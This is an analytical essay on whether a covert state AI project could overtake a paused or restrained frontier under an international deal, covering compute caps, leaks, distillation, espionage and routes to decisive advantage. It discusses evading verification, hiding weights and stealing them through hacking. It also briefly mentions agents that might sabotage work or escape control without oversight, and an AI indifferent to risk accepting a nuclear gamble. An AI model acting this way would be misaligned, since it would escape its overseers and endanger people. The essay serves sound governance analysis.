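Limiting the compute for research has a much larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies spend no more than 15 percent of their compute on making AI more capable and use the rest to serve customers and study safety. In their illustrative example, a company today spends 64 percent. By the AI Futures Project's rule, cutting that share to 15 percent would make research about three times slower. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in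 January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

| Restraint | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | 4 weeks to TED-AI, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months to TED-AI |
| Research limited to 15 percent of compute | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

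All of these figures come from models built by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak evidence, and an error in the assumed value of compute would affect them all. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers because it follows from how much of the research process each restraint leaves unrestricted.

Pachocki suggests another kind of limit, under which developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they understood AI behaviour better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other measures. For instance, a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and its loss would be higher than its abilities would suggest. Pachocki also concedes that the measure does not capture progress made after pretraining.

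A government planning to cheat would lose little by postponing a training run, for the same reason that Anthropic would. It could stop all its large runs, pass every inspection of its big data centres, and keep a modest research team working in secret. If it later broke the deal, it could put several years of private discoveries into a single run. Under a deal that restrains only training, such a government would give up little except the use of its newest models in the meantime.

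It would not slow lawful developers much either, so they would be hard to overtake. If the intelligence explosion would otherwise take a year, they would still move at half their normal speed on average even under the 15 percent cap. In Gan's calibration, a follower cannot overtake a leader that maintains about an eighth of its normal speed. Nothing in the table slows lawful developers nearly that much, but a ban on frontier research would.

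## What a covert project could take from the open world

A covert project starts with whatever its government holds on the day a deal takes effect, and it can add whatever it later gets from lawful developers. A strict deal can cut that later supply to almost nothing by stopping lawful research. It can do much less about the initial stock, because weights and code are files, and a government could keep copies while claiming to have deleted them all.

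### The stock on the first day

Pre-deal models are the most useful part of the stock. A government can get some from its own companies, by request or by order. It can also download open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese and trail the frontier by some months. It may also hold weights its spies stole. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that protecting weights from foreign adversaries would take a level of security never seen before.

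A ban on training leaves all these models usable, because running a finished model takes far less compute than making it. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, anyone may keep up to sixteen H100s outside a monitored site. At 80 gigabytes each, sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes if each weight takes up one byte, so even a permitted cluster could run one. The 500,000 H100e in the Plan A story could run about 31,000 copies. A project can also get more out of an old model without a training run, by giving it better tools and more time on each problem.

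The proposed deals differ in how they treat existing models. Scher and colleagues would let monitored data centres keep serving them. Under Plan A, models that do AI research may run only inside closely guarded research data centres, and models that help design robots or chips, or that work on dangerous biology, must leave a record of what they do. It allows unrecorded private use only for models behind the frontier. The proposals to dismantle the chip supply chain would remove the hardware that runs models but leave the weights alone. None of these rules reaches a copy that a government has already hidden, so the main limit on using that copy is the number of hidden chips.

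Training code and data are also part of the stock. Code is easy to copy, and it contains thousands of small choices that published papers leave out. Data can be harder to obtain later. The AI Futures Project lists software built around particular chips and large libraries of practice tasks for reinforcement learning among the forms of progress that spread least easily. The difficulty of obtaining these libraries matters less to a state whose own companies built them before the deal.

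How long the stock stays valuable depends on how fast the lawful frontier moves. If the frontier halts, a frontier model from the day of the deal will still be as good as any lawful model ten years later. If the frontier moves at a tenth of racing speed, roughly the average in the Plan A story, the same model will be behind by half a year of racing progress after five years and by a year of it after ten.

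### A workforce as well as a product

A government that kept a pre-deal model would now have more than a useful product, because models have recently begun to do part of the research that leads to better models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a public measure of how much of this research they do. According to a Reuters report on the first results, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026), Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. It collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work but was not fully autonomous in any part of it. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

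OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) breaks the work down by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

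The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs and serves models. That weakness would hurt a covert project more than a large company, because efficient serving code is one of the main ways to get more work out of scarce chips.

In a hypothetical survey in the same report, OpenAI's median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's compute to keep the agents, which gives a rough measure of their value. If a team broke even on this trade, its agents must be speeding up its work by about 20 percent under Gan's square-root rule, or about 32 percent under the AI Futures Project's steeper rule.

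METR's estimate for Anthropic is higher. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes research about 1.8 times as fast. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the factor of two could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The estimate also rests mostly on tasks with clear answers.

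A project that inherited the models of autumn 2026 would work perhaps 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast as the same team without them. This speedup would not offset its shortage of chips, since the leading laboratories had the same help. The fourteenfold slowdown calculated earlier already assumes AI researchers as good as the laboratory's, and a project without them would be even slower.

### Why the date of the deal matters

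These figures are rising so fast that a lag of a few months greatly changes what a covert project would start with. In August, a government whose best model trailed Anthropic's by five months would have had a model similar to Claude in March, which led 1 percent of the research, compared with 26 percent in August. A year later, even a lagging government may have models that do most of the research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

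One of Plan A's authors worries much more about covert projects if a deal comes late, meaning after AI has automated coding. The deal in the story comes about a year before that point. The author thinks things look very good in that case, and would look even better if the deal came significantly earlier.

If a deal comes late, a cheater can skip most of its recruiting and has less work left to do. In Gan's scenario, the work leading to TED-AI takes 18 months. A covert project running at a fourteenth of full speed would need 21 years to do it. If the deal came three months before the end of that work, the project would need three and a half years to finish, and it would already have models halfway up Gan's capability scale.

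But governments may find an early deal harder to sign. The same author expects political support to grow as AI affects the world more, and so thinks something like Plan A will become more feasible later, if it isn't too late by then. The AI Futures Project also worries that safety research done on early models may not carry over to later ones. If a pause began well before AI could do research, cheaters would have less to work with, but honest developers might also learn less about the systems they need to make safe.

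### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

Automated AI researchers run on chips, and a covert project needs those same chips for experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI able to fully automate its own development could produce dramatically better AI within months, even with no new chips. It argues that developers could plausibly work around two obstacles: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. But its scenario starts from whatever compute the developer has when it automates its research. If a leading laboratory would need six months, a covert project at a fourteenth of the speed would need seven years.

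The number of researchers would not limit a covert project. If each agent kept one H100e busy, a workforce the size of Anthropic's in August would use 30,000 chips, or 6 percent of a stock of 500,000. If each agent needed ten, the same workforce would use 60 percent. The lower figure is probably closer, since one group of chips can usually serve many copies of a model at once.

To find the best division, suppose that progress depends on both uses of the chips:

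speed = constant × (chips running AI researchers)^a × (chips running experiments)^(0.78 − a)

The exponents sum to 0.78, which matches the AI Futures Project's rule for total compute. The value of a, which measures how much research labour matters, is disputed. Redwood Research's essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress doubles when research labour becomes about five times as fast, which gives a value of 0.43. Anthropic's estimate, as the essay interprets it, is that doubling progress would take labour about 40 times as fast, which gives 0.19.

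In this model, the best share of chips for running researchers is *a* divided by 0.78, which is 55 percent using Redwood Research's guess for *a* and 24 percent using Anthropic's estimate.

| Share of chips running AI researchers | Speed compared with the best split, if a = 0.43 | Speed compared with the best split, if a = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 94% |
| 25% | 85% | 100% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 90% |
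| 75% | 93% | 64% |
| 90% | 73% | 39% |

A covert project that didn't know which value was right could use a third of its chips for AI researchers and lose less than 8 percent of its speed either way, so choosing the split is not a serious difficulty.

The best share for AI labour is probably lower than the model's 55 percent. Redwood Research's guess is about researchers who work faster, while extra chips mostly provide more copies, which may duplicate each other's work. The example also assumes AI models that can do the research without people, which those of 2026 cannot. A project that inherited today's models would still need a small human staff to choose problems and check results.

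Supervising AI agents adds to the staff's work. Soni reports that Anthropic screens every action its agents take. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A hidden team would have to build a similar system with fewer people, or give its agents less oversight and risk them sabotaging the work or escaping its control.

### What the Soviet bomb project gained from spies

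After the deal starts, a covert project can still learn from lawful research by reading it or stealing it. The best-studied precedent is the Soviet atomic bomb, which *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* examines for lessons about AI.

The Soviet bomb project had help from both published information and spies. In August 1945 the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. The report left out important details, but it showed Soviet engineers which problems they had to solve and which approaches might work. Spies filled in many of the gaps with about 10,000 pages of technical material, including two separate copies of the plutonium bomb design. Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees were spies.

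The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway judges that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. By his estimate, espionage cut the project's length by about a third to two-fifths, counting from the American test in July 1945. The historian Michael Gordin questions whether the Soviets saved any time, because they checked the stolen material so laboriously, but agrees that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty.

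The episode also shows how leaked methods can undermine controls on materials. The Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, which made one type of bomb slow and expensive for the Soviets to build. The stolen design used plutonium, which they could produce from poorer ore. A method that needed fewer chips could similarly undermine a deal based on counting chips.

Some knowledge is hard to steal by copying documents. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of research taste, a sense of which problems are worth pursuing that students usually learn by working with an experienced scientist. The paper predicts that spies will matter most if AI advances through abstract insights that are easy to write down, and less if it advances mainly through scale. Models that do research may make research taste easier to steal, since someone who obtains their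 weights also obtains some of whatever taste they have.

### How much would leak under each set of rules

RAND, an American research institute, counts new techniques and design know-how among the most strategically valuable assets in AI, and companies treat them that way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

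Plan A would largely end this secrecy between companies. The AI Futures Project considered three sets of rules for lawful research:

- Full research transparency publishes nearly all code, methods and experiments, and keeps weights and some of the training data secret.
- Filtered transparency puts researchers and their chips inside a guarded perimeter. Auditors from both countries work there and send out redacted reports. Researchers can leave, and the team expects most leaks to come through them.
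- Strict secrecy, which the team calls algorithmic security, keeps researchers and auditors inside for long periods with almost no communication.

A co-author of the plan estimates that covert projects could use 38 percent of total lawful progress under full transparency, 24 percent under filtered transparency and 7 percent under strict secrecy. The estimate assumes that half of progress comes from methods and data and half from training compute. A covert project gets the first half when methods leak. It can get the benefit of someone else's training compute only by obtaining the trained weights. Hence:

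share of progress leaked = ½ × share of methods and data leaked + ½ × share of weights leaked

For full transparency, this is half of 67 percent plus half of 10 percent, or 38.5 percent, which the co-author gives as 38. For filtered transparency, it is half of 47 percent plus half of 1 percent, or 24 percent. For strict secrecy, it is half of 14 percent plus half of 0.1 percent, or just over 7 percent.

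Some copies of the co-author's table label the figures of 67, 47 and 14 percent as the share "defended". That must be a mistake, because it would mean that 43 percent of progress would leak under strict secrecy and only 21.5 percent under full publication. The AI Futures Project also gives these figures elsewhere as the share leaked.

The team, whose members are not security experts, calls its leak figures very rough and says it would welcome experts' forecasts. The totals are sensitive to the assumed sources of progress and to the security of weights. If methods and data supplied only a fifth of progress, as might happen if Plan A succeeded in making compute the main driver, the total under full transparency would fall to 21 percent. If half of all weights leaked, the total would rise to 58.5 percent under full transparency and 32 percent under strict secrecy.

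A 10 percent leak of model weights is better understood as a one in ten chance of losing a whole model than as an average, because a model is stolen whole. The thief also gets the benefit of any unpublished methods used to build it. The AI Futures Project thinks that such a loss need not be fatal early on, but that protecting weights will probably be essential once models match top human experts. Its design would limit all data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte per second and copy everything that leaves to a public database. At that rate, a 1,000-gigabyte model would take more than eleven days to transfer.

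### What the leaks do to the race

The leak estimates can be added to the earlier comparison of speeds. In the Plan A story, the covert project's own research moves at a fourteenth of racing speed, or about 7 percent, and lawful development averages about 10 percent. If the project also receives a fixed share of lawful progress, then:

covert speed = own research + share leaked × lawful speed

The lawful side pulls ahead only if it makes more progress that does not leak than the covert project makes through its own research. The table assumes that the two sides start level and that the hidden chips do not wear out.

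| Rules for lawful research | Share leaked | Lawful speed needed to stay ahead | Covert project's position after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | 38% | 11.5% of racing speed | About five weeks of racing progress ahead |
| Filtered transparency | 24% | 9.4% | Just over two weeks behind |
| Strict secrecy | 7% | 7.7% | About two and a half months behind |

With no leaks, the project would be about three and a half months behind. Full transparency would therefore turn a modest deficit into a slight lead. This sum exaggerates the effect because it double-counts published methods that the hidden team would have found itself. Failing chips would also slow the project's own research. But the margins are narrow enough that the choice of rules could decide which side is ahead.

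The AI Futures Project recognizes that the rules it prefers would reveal the most to covert projects. It chose full transparency because it considers badly designed regulation a greater danger than covert projects, and because it thinks outside scientists need to see the research to catch mistakes. It also thinks keeping methods secret from a capable state is extremely difficult, so it relies on regulators to slow the discovery of new methods.

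Planned Obsolescence, a blog on which a METR staff member discusses Plan A, describes a level of openness at which anyone could see almost anything an AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. People working for a covert project could presumably do the same, testing ideas on lawful chips instead of the project's own, although public logs would show what they had tested. The blog predicts that the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China under full transparency. That would also shrink the gap that a Chinese covert project had to close.

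Under a halt on research, there are no new findings to leak. Compared with full transparency, a halt slows the covert project from about 11 percent of racing speed to 7 percent, but it slows the lawful side from 10 percent to zero.

### Learning from a model's answers

Through distillation, a follower can improve its own model by training it on a stronger model's answers. This doesn't require seeing the stronger model's weights or code, and it takes fewer resources than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. The follower still needs chips for the training and access to the stronger model.

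American officials and advocacy groups say that Chinese companies do this on a large scale. Congressional investigators concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek and similar developers, which focus on models that use little compute, had benefited from extracting the capabilities of American models and from training on restricted Nvidia chips. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, alleges that the Chinese government and Chinese companies are running a broader campaign that includes both distillation and outright theft. It says the campaign is meant to sabotage as well as steal.

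The size of China's lag is indirect evidence that a great deal spreads, whatever the route. McGuire puts the lag at eight months and the AI Futures Project at four to eight. In Plan A's figures for the period just before the deal, China has about a tenth as much compute as the United States. A country with a tenth of the compute that worked alone would move at a sixth of American speed under the AI Futures Project's rule, or about a third under Gan's, and would fall further behind every year. If China is instead keeping a roughly steady distance, 68 to 83 percent of its speed must come from something other than its own compute. That range includes the 81 percent that Gan's catch-up model attributes to diffusion.

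Copying accounts for only part of the remainder. Chinese researchers have had strong reasons to find methods that save compute, and they publish many of these methods. Both countries also divide their chips among several companies, so the national totals may misstate the difference in chips between the two leading laboratories. Still, a country with so few chips probably could not stay within eight months of the leader without learning a great deal from it.

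A covert project would probably find distillation harder than a company does today. Under Plan A's rules on records, it could avoid being observed only by distilling from models behind the frontier, and it would learn less from them.

Under a halt, the best lawful models would be those from before the deal that were still in service. A cheater from the leading country would already have their weights, so it would gain nothing from their answers. A cheater from a country eight months behind could use the answers to close much of that gap, and the models would not improve in the meantime. To go beyond them, the cheater would have to rely on its own research.

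## How large a lead would have to be to matter

If a covert project does pass the restrained frontier, its government's gain depends on the size of the lead. Gan separates a lead in calendar time from a lead in capability. Another measure is usable power, meaning what the leader can do to its rivals with better AI, such as disabling their networks, winning a war or taking over their markets. A lead of many months can be a small lead in capability, and a government may have no way to use a large one.

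Most published figures are in calendar time, because it is the easiest to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score and counts the days since a commercial model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, scored 337 on an index of general ability, and the overall leader scored 368. A commercial model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time between that release and 3 December.

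Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the frontier by four months on average since January 2026. That lag equals 8 points on Epoch's own index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the frontier gains about 2 points a month. If a deal cut that pace to a tenth, a four-month lead would amount to less than 1 point, and an 8-point lead would take 40 months to build.

Hacking skill gives a similar result. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. A project with a seven-month lead would have 1.8 times its rival's capability at the slower rate and 2.8 times at the faster one. At a tenth of the faster rate, it would be 11 percent ahead.

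The covert project in the Plan A story does its own research at a fourteenth of racing speed, so six months of its work equal 13 days of racing progress. If it started level with a halted frontier, it would need seven years to build a lead of six months of racing progress. If lawful developers kept moving at a twentieth of racing speed, it would need about 23 years to build the same lead.

However, a lead also lasts longer when lawful developers are restrained. If they were racing, they would make up thirteen days of racing progress in about two weeks. With frontier development halted, the lead lasts until someone notices it and restarts development, and in the meantime the cheater can look for ways to use it.

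Usable power also depends on how many chips a developer has to run its model. The project could run only one copy of its model for every 400 copies of a similar-sized model that lawful developers could run. A slightly better model would not make up for that.

### Bostrom's argument and the case against it

The usual definition of decisive strategic advantage comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has one if its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project could do a lot of harm without meeting this standard.

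Bostrom's argument depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, defines a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes, hours or days. A project with a one-month lead would finish a week-long takeoff before the runner-up started. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, that lead hardly matters, and many projects will be partway through at once.

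The moderate case is the hard one, and the closest to the roughly year-long intelligence explosion in the earlier calculations. Bostrom expects a crossover point after which most further improvement comes from the AI's own work. Progress then accelerates, so a constant lead in months becomes a growing lead in capability. Bostrom thinks this could give the front-runner a decisive advantage even if the takeoff isn't fast. A project that reached strong superintelligence some months before anyone else might have time to disable every rival project.

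This reasoning works less well for a project short of chips. Bostrom's front-runner is safe from being overtaken because nobody else can move faster, but a covert project is ahead only while others hold back. After almost five years, the covert project would be only a third of the way through a takeoff that a leading laboratory could finish in one year. If lawful developers then restarted from the beginning at racing speed, they would overtake it in a little over four months.

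Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection in the reading group's next instalment, *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014). He argues that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still have only a modest share of world output. With a 1,000-fold gain, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces, which could confiscate whatever it had built. He accepts that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised everyone else.

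Another participant replied that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world, because it might need to beat only the main armies, or it could steal what others produce. This reply is stronger for a covert state project than for the private team Christiano had in mind, because a state already has an army and an economy, and a hidden project would be a surprise.

KatjaGrace adds that before the crossover, most improvements come from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving about as fast as the leader. A halt would remove this protection against one project pulling ahead.

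Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that domination is possible even if progress is gradual and spread across many projects, because nations with better technology have historically dominated others without any sudden jump. Kokotajlo estimates that a lead of three years could be enough if AI made technology advance 10 times faster, or 0.3 years if it advanced 100 times faster. Either lead equals 30 years of progress at the ordinary rate. The argument fails if AI also makes secrets leak ten or more times faster, since followers could then keep up.

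Leaks might instead slow down once AI systems do all the research. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that no human would then know the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else with a big enough head start in the intelligence explosion ("Years definitely, months maybe"). This assumes that other countries don't attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. A country caught breaking a deal about superintelligence could not count on that.

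### Growing larger than everyone else

The essay under discussion there, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), considers a route to domination that involves no attack at all. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so their relative sizes stay about the same. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster:

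output after time t = starting output / (1 − k × starting output × t)

The constant k sets the overall pace. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and the other with 40 percent. By this formula, the larger bloc's share reaches 99 percent when its economy has grown about 200-fold and the smaller bloc's has tripled.

A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world, because the other countries can trade among themselves and grow as one unit. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought thinks a similar gain could take the United States alone to about 70 percent.

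According to the essay, the most convincing objection is that followers can copy technology the leader had to invent. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country, so American AI companies would make the most money by telling, for example, German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and the new machines would then be in Germany. The essay concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

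A covert project can't take this route and stay hidden. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish an intelligence explosion from the technology and industrial explosions that might follow. A state could perhaps hide an intelligence explosion in a few warehouses, but it could not hide a 200-fold rise in industrial output. It would have to reveal itself and then keep growing for years while its rivals decided how to respond.

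The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrial nations pulled away from the rest, and describes the administration's policy as laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI. A rival that read this would have a reason to keep a covert project as insurance, even if it doubted it could ever dominate anyone.

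### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

Military force would be quicker than growth, if it worked. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead would be equivalent to more than ten years of ordinary military progress.

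The political scientist James Fearon thinks an economic advantage from AI would not be enough to overcome a country's nuclear deterrent. Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025) uses the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but which nobody can safely invade. Before nuclear weapons, a country that size would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Fearon argues that if America's existing advantages can't overcome North Korea's deterrent, a further economic advantage from AI won't either.

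To overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, and destroy them at the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed in an operation nobody can rehearse. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, the whole strike would have about a 37 percent chance of working. The target could make the strike harder by adding decoys.

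Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. An attacker could use missiles that change course at random, underwater drones, or small bombs smuggled into the country in advance. Countries already keep their nuclear command systems partly disconnected from outside networks and could isolate them further. A cyberattack on them would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would also need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

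Fearon expects some advantages from a lead. Better targeting could help a country seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital, and China might use it to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If one side could find every intrusion in its own systems and disable the other's communications, its conventional forces could become much stronger for a while. But turning ideas into military power takes time, because factories still have to build new weapons and soldiers have to learn to use them.

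Believers in a decisive advantage can answer that Fearon is judging a superintelligence only by methods people have already thought of. Fearon replies that if we may assume any ability consistent with physics, we can imagine endless threats with no defence, and policy becomes impossible to discuss. Fearon admits having no answer to one imagined ability, AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, but considers mass mind control fanciful.

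Fearon's case is probably weakest on timing when the project is covert. Many of the countermeasures, such as better decoys and stricter separation of networks, are steps a country would take after seeing a threat coming. If the project stayed hidden, its rivals might not know they needed them. This matters more for computer networks that nobody has checked with a comparable AI than for submarines already at sea.

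Leaders may also act on mistaken beliefs about a lead. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that for stability, what leaders believe about AI matters more than how close anyone is to building it. A government's false belief that its secret AI could win a nuclear war would be dangerous. A separate RAND report on scenarios for world power calls the largest effects of such AI "perhaps unlikely but significant".

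### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for a little over four years, but it did not dominate the world. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the monopoly from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

The United States took much longer to build a usable arsenal. The Past's *The ultimate arms race* counts 9 American bombs at the end of 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 at the end of 1948 and 299 by the summer of 1950. Military planners thought they needed about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). By that standard, the country had about an eighth of the bombs it needed near the end of its monopoly, and about three-quarters in 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

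In 1946 the U.S. armed forces had few atomic bombs and lacked the teams to assemble them. President Truman looked "grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947. The history site Weapons and Warfare reports that by January 1949 the armed forces had more than 120 aircraft able to carry atomic bombs, but only six assembly teams. According to The Past, no clear strategy had emerged for using the weapons.

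Members of a reading group run by KatjaGrace disagreed about whether a more ruthless government could have done better. One argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly replacing the bombs it used. The stockpile figures are evidence that it could not have replaced them quickly. Another member replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it, and it might have overrun the rest of Europe in response.

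A third believed that the United States would have refused the gamble even at a 50% chance of supremacy, because the alternative was destruction. An AI that was indifferent to risk might accept it, and so might a government that already expects to lose power.

The American atomic monopoly is good evidence that a lead of years does not bring dominance by itself. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an atomic bomb can't design a better bomb or run a factory. Software can also be copied almost instantly, whereas each bomb needed plutonium or enriched uranium. But a covert project with a fixed stock of chips would be in roughly the position of the United States in 1946, with a superior design but too few units to make full use of it.

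### Seven months ahead in hacking

Cyber operations are the main exception to the rule that power needs visible industry. The table compares them with the other routes, and the times in it are rough judgements.

| Route from AI to power | What it needs besides the AI | How long it takes | Who could see it coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Chips and a network connection | Hours to months | Very few people |
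| Propaganda and subversion | Chips and access to the media | Months to years | Platforms and intelligence agencies, in part |
| New conventional weapons | Factories, tests and trained forces | Years, or less with many robots | Anyone with satellites |
| Disarming nuclear strike | New weapons, and sensors to find hidden ones | Years, if it is possible | Rival governments, in part |
| Outgrowing the world | Most of an industrial economy | Several doublings of output | Everyone |

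An attack also costs little. Attacking one of AISI's simulated test networks involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a long attempt at about $85 with models Anthropic released in late 2025 and early 2026. The simulation has no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack, but a state could afford millions of attempts.

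The best evidence on how much a lead matters comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected organisations. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

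Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Its lead over competitors was smaller. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was two or three months ahead of the trend, or four to five months behind Mythos.

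The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one large organisations reported 142 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, so some of the rise may reflect more searching. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A model can be seven months ahead on tests and still add little when defenders have already searched the software thoroughly.

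Anthropic used its lead for defence, giving companies time to repair their software, but similar models became widely available within a few months. In August the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, matched Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor from June, on three new simulated networks.

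Repairs did not keep up everywhere. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody could limit such abilities to well-meaning users any longer. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a "Black October" of critical flaws that strained emergency responders. This harm was real, but it did not give anyone control of a rival state.

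Mythos is poor evidence about what a hostile owner could have done, because Anthropic announced the model and helped others prepare. A government that had kept it secret could have broken into many important systems before anyone repaired them. It could also have left backdoors that might outlast its lead, or stolen the weights of lawful models. Stealing weights would probably help a covert project most, because it would turn a brief lead in hacking into a lasting gain in AI.

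At a fourteenth of racing speed, the covert project would need about eight years to get as far ahead of a halted frontier as racing would take it in seven months. Defenders could spend those years repairing old software with the models they already had, and they would have far more chips for the work than the project had. If the project secretly improved its models' hacking ability, it might still find flaws that the defenders' models could not.

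### The thresholds

These views imply very different sizes for a lead that would matter. The last column of the table shows how long the covert project in the Plan A story would need to gain each lead, assuming it starts level with a halted frontier and its chips don't wear out.

| View | Lead that would matter | Time to build it in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, moderate takeoff | Some months of strong superintelligence | About 14 years to superintelligence, then some months alone |
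| Kokotajlo in 2019 | 0.3 to 3 years, depending on how fast technology advances | About 4 years at the lower end |
| Commenter on Forethought's essay | "Years definitely, months maybe" | 14 years for a one-year lead |
| Forethought | Over half of world output, with little copying by others | Impossible to build unseen |
| Fearon | None is enough to conquer a well-prepared nuclear state | Never |
| A hacking lead like that of Mythos | 7 months, for break-ins and theft but not domination | About 8 years |

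The conversion fails if the project finds a method that needs very little compute. It also fails at the upper end of Kokotajlo's range, because a year of racing progress brings the project to superintelligence, and nobody knows how fast it would advance after that.

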